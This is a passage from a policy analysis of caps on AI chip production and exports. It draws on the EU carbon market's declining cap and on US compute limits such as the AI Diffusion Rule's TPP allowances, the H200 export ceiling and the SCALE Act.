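The European Union has run a declining cap for more than a decade. Under its Emissions Trading System, power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies need a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, and the total number of permits falls each year. According to the European Commission, the yearly reduction was 1.74 percent until 2020, 2.2 percent from 2021 to 2023, and 4.3 percent from 2024, and it will be 4.4 percent from 2028.

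These percentages apply to the average number of permits issued per year from 2008 to 2012, so each percentage cuts the same number of permits every year. The cut was around 38 million permits a year between 2013 and 2020, according to the International Carbon Action Partnership's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*. A European Commission decision (2023) set the cut at 87.9 million from 2024, about 6 percent of that year's cap. A chip quota would have to fall about six times as steeply just to keep computing power constant.

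To offset compound growth in chip performance, the law would also have to cut the quota by a percentage of the previous year's quota. A cap that falls by equal amounts eventually reaches zero. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) explains that the present rate would bring the EU's cap to zero around 2040, further than the law requires, and proposes a rate of 3.7 percent for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 percent after that. A chip quota would reach zero much sooner. If a quota of one million chips fell by 375,000 a year, the cut would be right in the first year, but the quota would run out in the third.

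Europe wrongly forecast demand for permits. A large surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis, as the news site Emirates7 recounts, and companies were allowed to keep their unused permits. They carried 1.75 billion into 2013, nearly a full year's cap, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026). The recession caused only part of the surplus. Companies could also use about 1.1 billion credits for emission cuts outside the EU in place of permits, which added to it. For chips, the equivalent would be imports from countries that had not joined the cap.

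The remedy was the Market Stability Reserve, which adjusts supply by rule. If companies together hold more than 833 million unused permits, the reserve withholds some of the permits due for auction. If they hold fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million. At the end of 2025 they held 1,023 million, so the reserve will take in the excess, about 190 million, between September 2026 and August 2027. It also cancels the permits it holds above a limit. Since 2023 it has cancelled more than 3 billion (*EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*, The Brussels Times, 2026), over twice the cap for 2024.

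A chip regulator could also use a rule that corrects the schedule automatically, but it would need a different trigger from the carbon market's, which is the number of unused permits that build up when the cap is too loose. If chips improve faster than expected, makers still use every permit, and each permit allows more computing performance. A reserve for chips would therefore have to respond to the measured performance of the average chip, and the schedule was supposed to make that measurement unnecessary. Even the count of unused carbon permits can be disputed. The think tank Sandbag (2026) includes permits held in the carbon market's reserve and other official accounts, which brings its estimate of the surplus to 1,902 million, or 1.7 times a year's emissions.

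The other difference is how quickly the schedule would need correcting. The reserve began work in 2019, eleven years after the crisis. If a chip schedule assumed that performance would grow 36 percent a year and it grew 60 percent instead, the quota would allow six times the intended compute after eleven years. Europe could tolerate the delay partly because a saved permit still covers one tonne, however long its owner keeps it.

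The record also shows that a schedule may not hold. For years the revisions made the cap stricter, but in 2026 they began to loosen it. In April the Commission proposed to stop cancelling permits as a short-term response to high energy prices. The member states and the Parliament kept the cancellations but raised the limit above which they apply from 400 to 700 million, and the Parliament approved this on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The slower reductions after 2030 are still a proposal that the Parliament and the member states must decide on jointly, as the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026) notes. In *Out of balance*, an assessment for Germany's Öko-Institut, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026) calculate that the proposal would delay when the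 cap nears zero from 2039 to 2048, and they expect supply to exceed demand substantially in the 2030s. If a cut of 6 percent a year provokes this much resistance, one of 37.5 percent will provoke more, even though it is meant to leave buyers with the same computing power.

### Scheduled reviews

The obvious remedy for a bad forecast is to review it regularly. If a schedule assumed that chip performance would grow 36 percent a year and it actually grew 60 percent, the schedule would be 38 percent over its target at a two-year review, compared with 125 percent after five years without one.

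The reviewers would have to correct the level of the quota as well as the rate at which it falls. Changing the yearly cut from 26 to 37.5 percent stops the excess compute from growing but doesn't remove it. After five years without a review, only a one-time cut of 56 percent would bring compute back to the target. Europe has made similar corrections on a smaller scale. Its 2023 reform removed 90 million permits in 2024 and another 27 million in 2026, on top of the steeper yearly reductions. It also added 78.4 million permits when shipping joined the system. A chip cap would need a similar adjustment if it were extended to a new class of processor.

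Timing the reviews is harder because chips improve unevenly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the performance an average dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, but that it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell took over. Reviewers who met in mid-2024 and looked only at recent sales might have relaxed the cuts just before the jump. It would be better to hold reviews when a new generation begins to ship, and to count announced chips as well as those already sold. But announced speeds can be misread. Anyone who took the speed on Nvidia's March 2025 roadmap for a dense rate would have overestimated Rubin's TPP by 43 percent.

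The Commission's July proposal contains a useful model for what to do if the reviewers can't agree. Its slow reduction of 1.7 percent from 2036 assumes that the EU can buy enough good-quality carbon credits abroad. The Commission must report in January 2033 on whether it can, and if the credits are not available, the reduction will be 2.7 percent. Graichen and colleagues, who criticise much of the proposal, call this fallback a very positive element.

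For chips, the law could likewise set the steeper path as the default and let reviewers soften it only when sales data showed slower improvement. Suppose the default assumed growth of 76 percent a year, which requires a yearly cut of 43 percent, but chips improved by only 60 percent a year. After two years the cap would admit 17 percent less compute than intended, and the makers, who hold the sales data, would have a strong incentive to disclose it. That shortfall seems minor compared with a 38 percent overshoot that nobody has an interest in reporting.

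More frequent reviews would reduce the error further, but each one would reopen the argument over how to measure a chip's performance. Yearly reviews would remove most of the simplicity of a fixed schedule, so a regulator who held them might as well write the quota in units of performance.

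## Quotas written in Total Processing Performance

A regulator that sets a quota in TPP doesn't need to forecast how quickly chips will improve, because each chip uses up an amount of the quota equal to its own TPP rating. A quota equivalent to one million H100s a year is about 15.8 billion TPP. Makers could use it for a million H100s, 396,000 B200s, 264,000 B300s, 113,000 Rubins or any mixture of them. If they all switched from the B300 to Rubin, the permitted number of chips would fall by 57 percent in the year they switched, without a change to the law. Under a fixed schedule, the same switch could put that year's computing power 46 percent over the target.

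Indexing also removes the artificial advantage of bigger chips. Suppose the permit in the earlier example, which used invented prices, is worth $10,000 per H100-equivalent instead of $10,000 per chip. The weak chip then sells for $20,000, and the strong one, with 2.5 times the performance, sells for $55,000, of which $25,000 is for the permit. The strong chip therefore costs $22,000 per H100-equivalent, which is $2,000 more than the weak one, the same difference as without a cap. Indexing also makes saved permits less of a problem, because a permit for 15,832 TPP covers the same computing power whenever its owner uses it.

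The United States wrote quotas of this kind into its regulations in January 2025, though for exports and not for production.

### One allowance for every country

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with large exceptions. Buyers based in eighteen allied countries, including Japan and Germany, mostly did not need one. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. Hmaidi and Chang put the number of countries in between at about 120 in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, a comment for the German research institute MERICS.

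Each of these received the same allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The Bureau could raise it by up to 100 percent for a country whose government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Smaller orders came under a separate exception, and approved data-centre operators had their own allowances. The table converts the main figures, using the rack version of the B200 and Rubin's corrected rating of 140,000 TPP.

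| Allowance | Million TPP | In H100s | In B200s | In Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 19,750 | 5,640 |
| One country with government assurances | up to 1,580 | 99,800 | 39,500 | 11,290 |
| One buyer per year, small orders | 26.9 | 1,700 | 670 | 190 |
| One approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 15,800 | 4,520 |
| One approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 126,600 | 36,170 |

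Officials apparently started from round numbers of H100s, since every figure for operators is an exact multiple of 15,825. The White House fact sheet issued with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the allowances as 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 "advanced GPUs", but it specifies "today's" GPUs only for the 100,000. Anyone who took the 50,000 as a number of chips would have expected almost nine times as many Rubins as the rule allowed.

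If the Bureau had allowed each country 50,000 chips, a country that waited for Rubin could have imported the equivalent of 442,000 H100s. Because the limit was set in TPP, the country could import the equivalent of only 49,900 H100s, about a ninth as much, whichever chip it chose.

The accounting depends on an accurate rating for each chip. An official who used the overstated Rubin rating of 200,000 TPP would have stopped a country at 3,950 Rubins, 30 percent fewer than its quota allowed. That mistake would not have affected a cap on the number of chips.

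The allowance also covered only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a high performance density. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that Nvidia's H20 met neither condition, so a country could import H20s without using any of its allowance. About 330,000 H20s have the same combined peak speed as the 50,000 H100s a country was allowed.

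### The small-order exception

Under the small-order exception, a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP each calendar year without a licence. The limit covered shipments from all exporters together, and subsidiaries of one parent company shared it. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the Bureau within 30 days. Distributors could not use the exception, which made it easier to keep track of the final owner.

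According to the White House fact sheet, these orders did not count towards a country's allowance. The exception also reset every January, while the country's 790 million TPP had to last for three years. Ten buyers who each used the full exception for three years would together have imported 807 million TPP, more than their country's whole allowance. The rule limited how much each buyer could accumulate, which fits its aim of keeping clusters small, but it didn't limit their combined imports.

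Because the figure never rose, newer equipment used it up faster. A buyer could have imported nine 72-chip racks of B200s in a year, but only two of Rubins. Exporters also had to notify the Bureau in advance of any single shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. One rack of B200s is just under that threshold, at 2.88 million, and one rack of B300s is over it, at 4.32 million. A notice requirement meant for large shipments would soon have applied to an order for a single rack.

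### The schedule for approved operators

A data-centre company could avoid the country allowance by becoming a National Validated End User. The Bureau would grant this status after examining the company's security, ownership, customers and ties to the Chinese military. Each approved company would then have its own allowance in each country where the Bureau had approved it. The last column of the table compares the country's 790 million TPP with this company allowance.

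| Quarter | Operator's allowance (million TPP) | In H100s | Country allowance as a share of the operator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 125% |
| Q2 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 83% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 62% |
| Q4 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Q1 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 42% |
| Q2 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 29% |
| Q3 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 23% |
| Q4 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 18% |
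| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 16% |

Each figure caps the total the operator had installed in that country under the rule. An operator with 40,000 H100s in early 2025 could add 20,000 the next quarter, under a ceiling of 60,000.

Unlike the fixed country allowance, this table was a schedule based on a forecast. The Bureau of Industry and Security had studied how large a cluster developers needed to train the biggest AI models and how fast that size was likely to grow. It then set each allowance at roughly the size needed 12 months earlier, which it also described as one generation behind. This was meant to let approved operators grow quickly without ever catching up with the leading developers.

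We can recover the forecast by moving the table back a year. If operators were to have 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, the Bureau must have thought that the most advanced models needed about that many in early 2025. It must have expected them to need about 320,000 in early 2026. The table implies growth of about 2.8-fold a year, somewhat faster than the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI finds in the computing power of all AI chips sold.

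The Bureau's forecast was probably too low from the start. In March 2025 xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 H100s and H200s, two-thirds more than the implied 120,000. An approved operator could not have matched Colossus until July 2026, sixteen months later. This comparison isn't decisive, because the Bureau was estimating what training a leading model required, and a company may build a cluster larger than any one model needs. The schedule also stopped rising in 2027. Even if the forecast had been right until then, the intended 12-month gap would have widened to 21 months by the last quarter of that year.

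Writing the table in TPP could not prevent errors like these, because the Bureau still had to predict how much computing power the leaders would assemble, which depends on their money, electricity and plans as well as on the hardware. Using TPP did spare the Bureau from predicting how many chips of a given generation would make up 320,000 H100-equivalents. If the table had allowed 320,000 chips instead, an operator could have filled the quota with Rubins worth 2.8 million H100s.

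For this particular aim, a limit on the number of chips would have had one advantage over a limit in TPP. Each new generation improves both the leaders' chips and the operators', so a limit on numbers automatically lets the operators keep pace with that part of the leaders' growth. Officials would have had to forecast only the number of chips in a leading cluster, whereas a limit in TPP required them to forecast both the number and the performance. A limit on numbers allows more computing power as hardware improves, which defeats the purpose of a cap on total computing power but can be useful when the goal is to keep a constant distance from somebody else.

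The table also did not limit a country's total. Several approved operators could work in the same country, each with a full allowance. Five of them could have held 1.6 million H100-equivalents there in 2027, 32 times the country's own allowance. If the Bureau had vetted the owners, it evidently worried more about the size of each operator's cluster than about the number of chips in a country.

For large companies based in the United States and the eighteen allied countries, the rule set limits as percentages. A company with universal approval could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power, measured in TPP, outside those countries, and at most 7 percent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company with two million H100-equivalents could have put 140,000 of them in one country outside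 the group, and that figure would have grown with the company. Officials had to choose the percentages but did not have to forecast anything.

### How the Bureau meant to count

To draw on a country's allowance, an exporter applied for an export licence. The application gave the order's total TPP, found by multiplying each chip's TPP by the number of chips, and included a purchase order or an equally firm contract. The Bureau presumed approval until the country's total reached 790 million TPP and would refuse all applications after that. The allowance was first come, first served, and requiring a firm order stopped companies from reserving a share on speculation.

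Since a licence normally lasted for a year, the official total could count chips up to a year before they were delivered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a dashboard where the Bureau promised to publish running totals. Imports by approved operators were to be excluded from those totals, so a company that gained approval would stop using up other companies' allowance.

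A country might use its 790 million TPP over three years. In 2025 its companies buy 20,000 H100s, which use 317 million. In 2026 they buy 8,000 B200s, which use another 320 million. That leaves 153 million, enough for about 1,095 Rubins in 2027. The number of chips drops steeply each year, but the computing power they provide stays about the same in 2026 and falls by about half in 2027, only because less of the allowance remains.

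Chips imported before 2025 did not count toward a country's quota. A country that had bought heavily in 2024 therefore kept that advantage, because countries that had waited were held to the same limit.

The Bureau contradicted itself on the counting period. The preamble, which explains the rule, refers in one place to adding up the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". The regulation, reproduced in plain text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), adds it up cumulatively from 2025. The cumulative reading is surely right, because elsewhere the preamble also treats the allowance as one total for the whole period. If the total had gone back to zero each January, a country could have imported the equivalent of 150,000 H100s by the end of 2027, which is three times the intended number and a bigger difference than a whole generation of chips makes.

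Countries were to get back the TPP of chips that left service. The preamble lists loss, damage, failure, relocation and resale as reasons for a chip to stop counting. If 5,000 of the H100s in the example failed, the country would regain 79 million TPP and could import 565 more Rubins. Because the credit is in TPP, an owner would have to give up almost nine H100s to make room for one Rubin. Crediting chips this way settles the ambiguity in the MIRI draft treaty about what it means to "replace" an ageing chip.

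A resold chip may still be running in the same country. If that country was restricted, the sale would have needed a licence, so the Bureau would presumably have counted the chip again under its new owner. The list does not mention working chips that their owner has switched off. The regulation repeats the credit for approved operators but omits it from the clause that sets the country allowance, so the credit for countries was based only on the preamble.

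Approved operators had to report twice a year on the chips in each facility, including those lost or resold. An inspector could compare these reports with the purchase records. Without such a check, a credit for failed chips gives every owner a reason to report failures that never happened, and the reward grows as new chips become scarcer.

The rule let companies ship chips abroad for further production or storage without using a country's allowance, provided that they kept a record of what entered and left each site and updated it at least every six months. Without this exemption, a country that assembled servers for the rest of the world could have exhausted its allowance on machines it never used. A production cap would need a similar rule to avoid counting a chip twice, once at the packaging plant and again in the finished server.

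### Does a fixed performance quota tighten over time?

People often complain that a fixed allowance shrinks relative to everything around it, and the Bureau's own figures support this. In early 2025, a country could import a quarter more computing power than one approved operator could install there. By 2027, the operator's allowance had grown to more than six times the country's, which had not changed.

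Demand also grows. Suppose a country's purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the world's. If its companies want 5,100 H100-equivalents in 2025, they will want about 12,800 in 2026 and 31,900 in 2027, and the allowance just covers all three years. If they want 10,000 in 2025, the allowance runs out in the first half of 2027. If they want 20,000, it runs out in the second half of 2026, when most of the three-year demand is still to come.

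The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objects to the rule's purpose, which it describes as keeping frontier AI development out of reach for every country except the United States and a select group of allies. It predicts that the rule would probably fail and might backfire. The Bureau was fairly open about this aim, promising in the rule's preamble that buyers in restricted countries could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". A better index would not satisfy anyone who rejects that goal, because it only makes the limit more exact.

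The Indian defence institute IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* criticises the methods behind both the country and operator allowances as unclear. The criticism has more force against the country allowances. For operators, the Bureau at least named a target that outsiders could check, 12 months behind the leaders. The uniform country allowance of 790 million TPP gave India as much as Iceland, and it is hard to think of a demand forecast that would produce that result.

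Hmaidi and Chang reply that the national quotas were high enough to make little difference in the short run. That seems right for most of the 120 countries, because a buyer of 5,000 H100s in 2025 could have kept up with world growth until the end of 2027. But it doesn't hold for a country that wanted to host large data centres. Hmaidi and Chang also describe how the rule split the European Union, leaving ten members unrestricted and seventeen under quotas. A cloud company serving customers in Austria might have avoided the quota by building in Germany.

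The rule also provided ways around the standard allowances. Governments could double theirs by giving assurances, and companies could apply for operator status. Hmaidi and Chang describe the higher quota as a reward for countries that adopted equivalent controls against diversion to China. On that view, the tightening was useful to Washington, because an allowance that became slightly more restrictive each year would have made the reward more attractive. The Bureau planned to review the allowances every year. It declined to give figures beyond 2027, citing changes in security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry.

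Whether this counts as tightening depends on the comparison. The computing power allowed to a country stayed constant, which is the purpose of a performance quota. Measured by what developers could do with it, the allowance would have loosened. If the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, 50,000 H100-equivalents can do after two years what would earlier have taken 450,000. A country could still have fallen further behind the United States, even while training a better model every year.

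The objection about the frontier is much weaker against a worldwide production cap. The Diffusion Rule capped some countries' purchases while American companies bought as many chips as they could. A production cap in TPP would also limit the leading developers, so they could no longer pull further ahead of everyone else by buying more new chips. The objection about demand is stronger, because buyers could not avoid the cap by building in an unrestricted country. Permit prices would rise, and governments would face growing pressure to raise the quota.

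### How the rule ended

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported on 8 May that the Trump administration intended to replace the rule with something simpler. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Its stated reasons were about American innovation and dominance in AI, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the auditors of the US Congress. They had nothing to do with the choice of TPP as a unit.

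The text nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. The replacement was apparently the draft with the GB300 tiers that the Bureau withdrew in March. In May, GAO concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, and that the allowances were still legally in effect, though nobody was applying them.

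The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the Bureau never enforced the rule. There is therefore no record of a country using up its TPP quota or of an operator claiming credit for broken chips. The copy of the country dashboard on the Bureau's website is dated 15 January 2025, the day the rule was published.

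The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes that the Bureau kept a few earlier provisions, including the exception for chips still in production or storage. The Bureau also kept TPP as the unit, and the new rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and other embargoed countries.

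## Revising a performance quota or tying it to a moving benchmark

A quota of 15.8 billion TPP allows the same computing power every year until somebody changes the number, and governments have three ways to change it. Officials can choose a new figure when they think the old one is out of date. They can define the limit as a share of some other quantity, so that it moves with that quantity. Or they can keep it at a set distance from a competitor, as the Diffusion Rule did by holding approved operators about 12 months behind the leading developers. US officials and legislators have used or proposed all three, but always to limit what foreign buyers may have, and a method that works for one group of buyers may not work for a global cap.

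### American computer limits since 1993

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia. The limit applied to each machine and was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Presidents revised it seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). That averages about 2.4-fold a year.

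The table draws on GAO's audits, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) and a notice from the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), now the Bureau of Industry and Security. It leaves out the July 1999 and February 2000 steps.

| Date | Limit for China, Russia and similar countries (MTOPS) | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 (most exports) | – |
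| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians | Such computers had become impossible to control |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | Very rapid technological change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | National security and less regulatory burden |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Rapid technological advances |

The increases were uneven. The civilian limit rose by about 35 percent a year between January 1996 and August 2000 and then nearly sevenfold in the next sixteen months.

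The evidence for the increases was often thin. The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that claimed the computers were uncontrollable, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) concluded that the study lacked evidence for this claim. For the 2002 increase, the White House told Congress that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which come close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten in the spring of 2002 and found that only Unisys was making one. The prediction came from the industry, which had asked for a higher limit in August 2001, and the Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply.

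To prevent this, Congress had required the president since late 1997 to justify each increase by reporting on foreign supply, every military use of the newly exempt computers, and the consequences for national security. Five of the seven revisions came after that requirement. GAO repeatedly found the justifications incomplete, but the increases took effect anyway.

The State Department had a better argument than the one in the president's report. Buyers could link many small, unlicensed computers into a large one, so a limit on each machine no longer achieved much. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) supports this, reporting that engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts when the limit was 28,000. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single machine of the same rating. Either way, clustering is a much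 smaller problem for a production quota, which adds up the performance of all the chips, so buying many small ones avoids it only if they are too weak to be counted.

Technological progress can be a good reason to raise a limit on each machine, because a fixed limit would eventually require officials to license ordinary office computers. But it is a poor reason to raise a quota on total computing power. If chips improve 60 percent a year and officials raise a TPP quota at the same rate, manufacturers can make the same number of chips each year, and the quota loosens as fast as a fixed cap on units. A treaty could guard against this by listing acceptable grounds for an increase and leaving better hardware off the list.

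Government and industry experts had told GAO by 2000 that MTOPS was outdated and did not handle new processor designs, but the government did not replace it until 2006. That year, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* introduced Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum for coordinating export controls, had agreed on the formula in December 2005. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*, the president justified the change by saying that the new formula was more accurate and easier to calculate.

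The president set a new limit at the same time. Changing the unit and the limit together makes it hard for outsiders to see how much the limit has moved. A production treaty could address this by requiring the new limit to allow the same computing power as the old one on the day of the change, and by treating any increase as a separate decision. The limit rose again under the new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance. The Wassenaar countries agreed to an increase in December 2009, and the United States followed in 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

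More recent proposals would restrict officials more tightly. The SAFE Chips Act, a Senate bill on sales to China, would fix the technical limits for 30 months, after which the Commerce Secretary could change them once he or she had briefed Congress (Congress.wiki's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*). The freeze would probably restrict officials more than the briefing, because the reports to Congress had little effect on the computer limits.

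If governments must agree on each revision to a production cap, a quota set in TPP is much safer than one set in chips, because the computing power it allows stays the same when they can't agree on a new figure.

### Half of what American customers bought

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China combines fixed limits on each chip with a relative limit on the total. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within the limits on each chip, which are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials presume that they will refuse a licence for anything faster. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

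The relative limit, half the total TPP that American customers have received, applies to each product separately and counts from its first commercial shipment in the United States. For a single product it is simply a ratio of units:

chips to China × TPP per chip ≤ 0.5 × chips to US customers × TPP per chip

Every H200 has the same TPP, so the limit lets China receive one H200 for every two that American customers have received. The Bureau could have written the limit in chips instead of TPP with the same result.

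The unit would matter if the Bureau had pooled different products. Suppose American customers had bought 1.7 million H200s and 2 million B300s (the B300 figure is invented). A cap at half of their combined TPP would be about 73 billion, enough for 4.6 million H200s. Under the actual rule, China's ceiling would be 850,000 H200s, however many B300s Americans bought.

*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the same figure, 850,000. It estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers. Adding the MI325X brings the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026. If the administration licensed every chip that newly qualifies, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million.

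*The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the ceiling at about one million H200s and possibly another million H100s. McGuire's H200 figure is higher because it counts all two million as American sales. A 15 percent difference is small for estimates like these, since Nvidia doesn't publish sales of each model by country.

Although the rule's ceiling depends on American sales, it is now almost fixed. CNAS notes that American purchases of the H200 have levelled off because customers moved on to better chips. Nvidia could still raise the ceiling by selling more H200s in the United States, perhaps at a discount, since every two sold there allow one more to go to China. But that would use scarce manufacturing capacity on an old product. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have a ceiling of zero, because no American customer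 would have bought it.

The ceiling would be far looser if the government let newer chips qualify. McGuire calculates that the same formula applied to the GB300 could allow 2.5 million of them into China in 2027. By TPP, those chips equal about 9.5 million H100s, compared with one million under the H200 ceiling. Most of the restriction therefore comes from the limit of 21,000 TPP per chip, a fixed number that officials can raise.

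No later rule appears to have changed the 50 percent ceiling. In early 2026, officials discussed adding a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese customer. The November rule on remote access does not alter the ceiling, judging by Morrison Foerster's summary. CNAS points out that the administration can license exports above the ceiling. The ceiling may have had little practical effect, because Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country.

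### A limit that follows China's best chip

In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed a different benchmark, which he calls a rolling technical threshold. American companies would sell China only chips marginally better than the best one it could make itself in commercial quantities. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess that Chinese chip, and the Bureau would set limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth based on the assessment.

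Moolenaar wanted to measure the limit up from China's own technology, whereas the Diffusion Rule had measured back from the leaders. In the letter, he objects to formulas such as selling China America's fourth-best chip, because each new Nvidia generation would let China buy better chips. Under the rolling threshold, a better chip from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would raise China's limit, but Nvidia's Rubin would not.

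Moolenaar added a limit on China's total computing power, so that China could not make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Its own chips and its imports together should provide no more than 10 percent of the American total. The United States could enforce this limit only by refusing exports, which would not be enough if China's own chips alone exceeded 10 percent.

In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It replaces the "marginal improvement" with 110 percent of the best qualifying chip's performance. To qualify, a chip must be in regular production at a volume that could meet at least 25 percent of the yearly demand for AI hardware in China and the other countries the bill covers. If no chip qualifies, officials must refuse all sales. The bill also lowers the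 limit on the total from 10 percent to 5 percent and counts chips abroad that Chinese companies own or can use remotely toward that limit. Exports that pass these tests would still have to meet the 50 percent condition from the January rule.

The SCALE Act might well have acted as a complete ban at first. CNAS estimates China's 2026 production at about 390,000 H200-equivalents, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered two million H200s. If demand is the sum of the two, all Chinese chips would meet about 16 percent of it, but the bill requires 25 percent from one model. Even the most favourable estimate CNAS cites, 600,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, would be only about 22 percent of demand when counted in units.

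China can influence this benchmark mainly by making better chips in large numbers, which is hard to fake. Errors by American analysts are a greater risk. The bill forbids lowering the limit from one year to the next unless the Secretary identifies a specific security threat, so a single overestimate of Chinese technology could keep the limit too high for years. The bill is also stricter than the old computer law about changing the measures used. The Secretary could not change them until two years after the first assessment, and either of two congressional committees could block a change by objecting.

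The SCALE Act went to committee and was not among the three bills on China's access to AI hardware that Senate negotiators planned to attach to the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip export bills to the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

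### What 10 percent of a growing total allows

The computing power allowed under a 10 percent share grows as fast as the American total. If chip sales keep growing at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5-fold a year, the installed total will grow at about the same pace. The table assumes that the American total also grows at this rate, from an invented starting point of 10 million H100-equivalents.

| Year | US total (million H100-equivalents) | 10 percent share | 5 percent share |
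|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 63 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 156 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 391 | 39.1 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 977 | 97.7 | 48.8 |

During the third year, China's permitted 10 percent grows larger than the entire American total at the start. This cap loosens by 150 percent a year, compared with about 60 percent for a cap on units and 40 percent for a cap on wafers.

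Moolenaar wants "an overwhelming and ever-widening gap", and the proposal would produce one in absolute terms, with the gap in the table growing from 9 million H100-equivalents to 879 million. But that would do little to reassure anyone worried about what a developer can do with a given amount of computing power. If China's limit were fixed at one million H100-equivalents instead, its share would fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent in five years. CNAS similarly argues that America's lead would widen if the permitted volume of H200 exports stayed the same while American computing power roughly tripled each year.

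A share can also be expressed as a delay. If the reference total grows by a constant factor each year, then

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ share) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

With growth of 2.5-fold a year, a 10 percent share keeps China about 2.5 years behind the American total, and a 5 percent share keeps it about 3.3 years behind. The Diffusion Rule assumed growth of about 2.8-fold a year, so its 12-month delay amounted to a 36 percent share by the same formula.

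Neither a share nor a delay sets a fixed maximum, and the two behave differently when growth changes. If American growth slowed to 60 percent a year, a 10 percent share would put China almost five years behind, while a delay fixed at 2.5 years would let its share rise to about 31 percent. Legislators who care about the balance of power should therefore choose a share, and those who want time to prepare for what each level of computing power makes possible should choose a delay.

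### Why a worldwide cap needs an absolute figure

All these relative limits take their benchmark from outside the group they restrict. China's ceiling for H200s is based on American purchases, and the limit on what American companies may sell would be based on Chinese technology. A cap on the whole world's production can't be set this way because there is no outside group to use as a benchmark.

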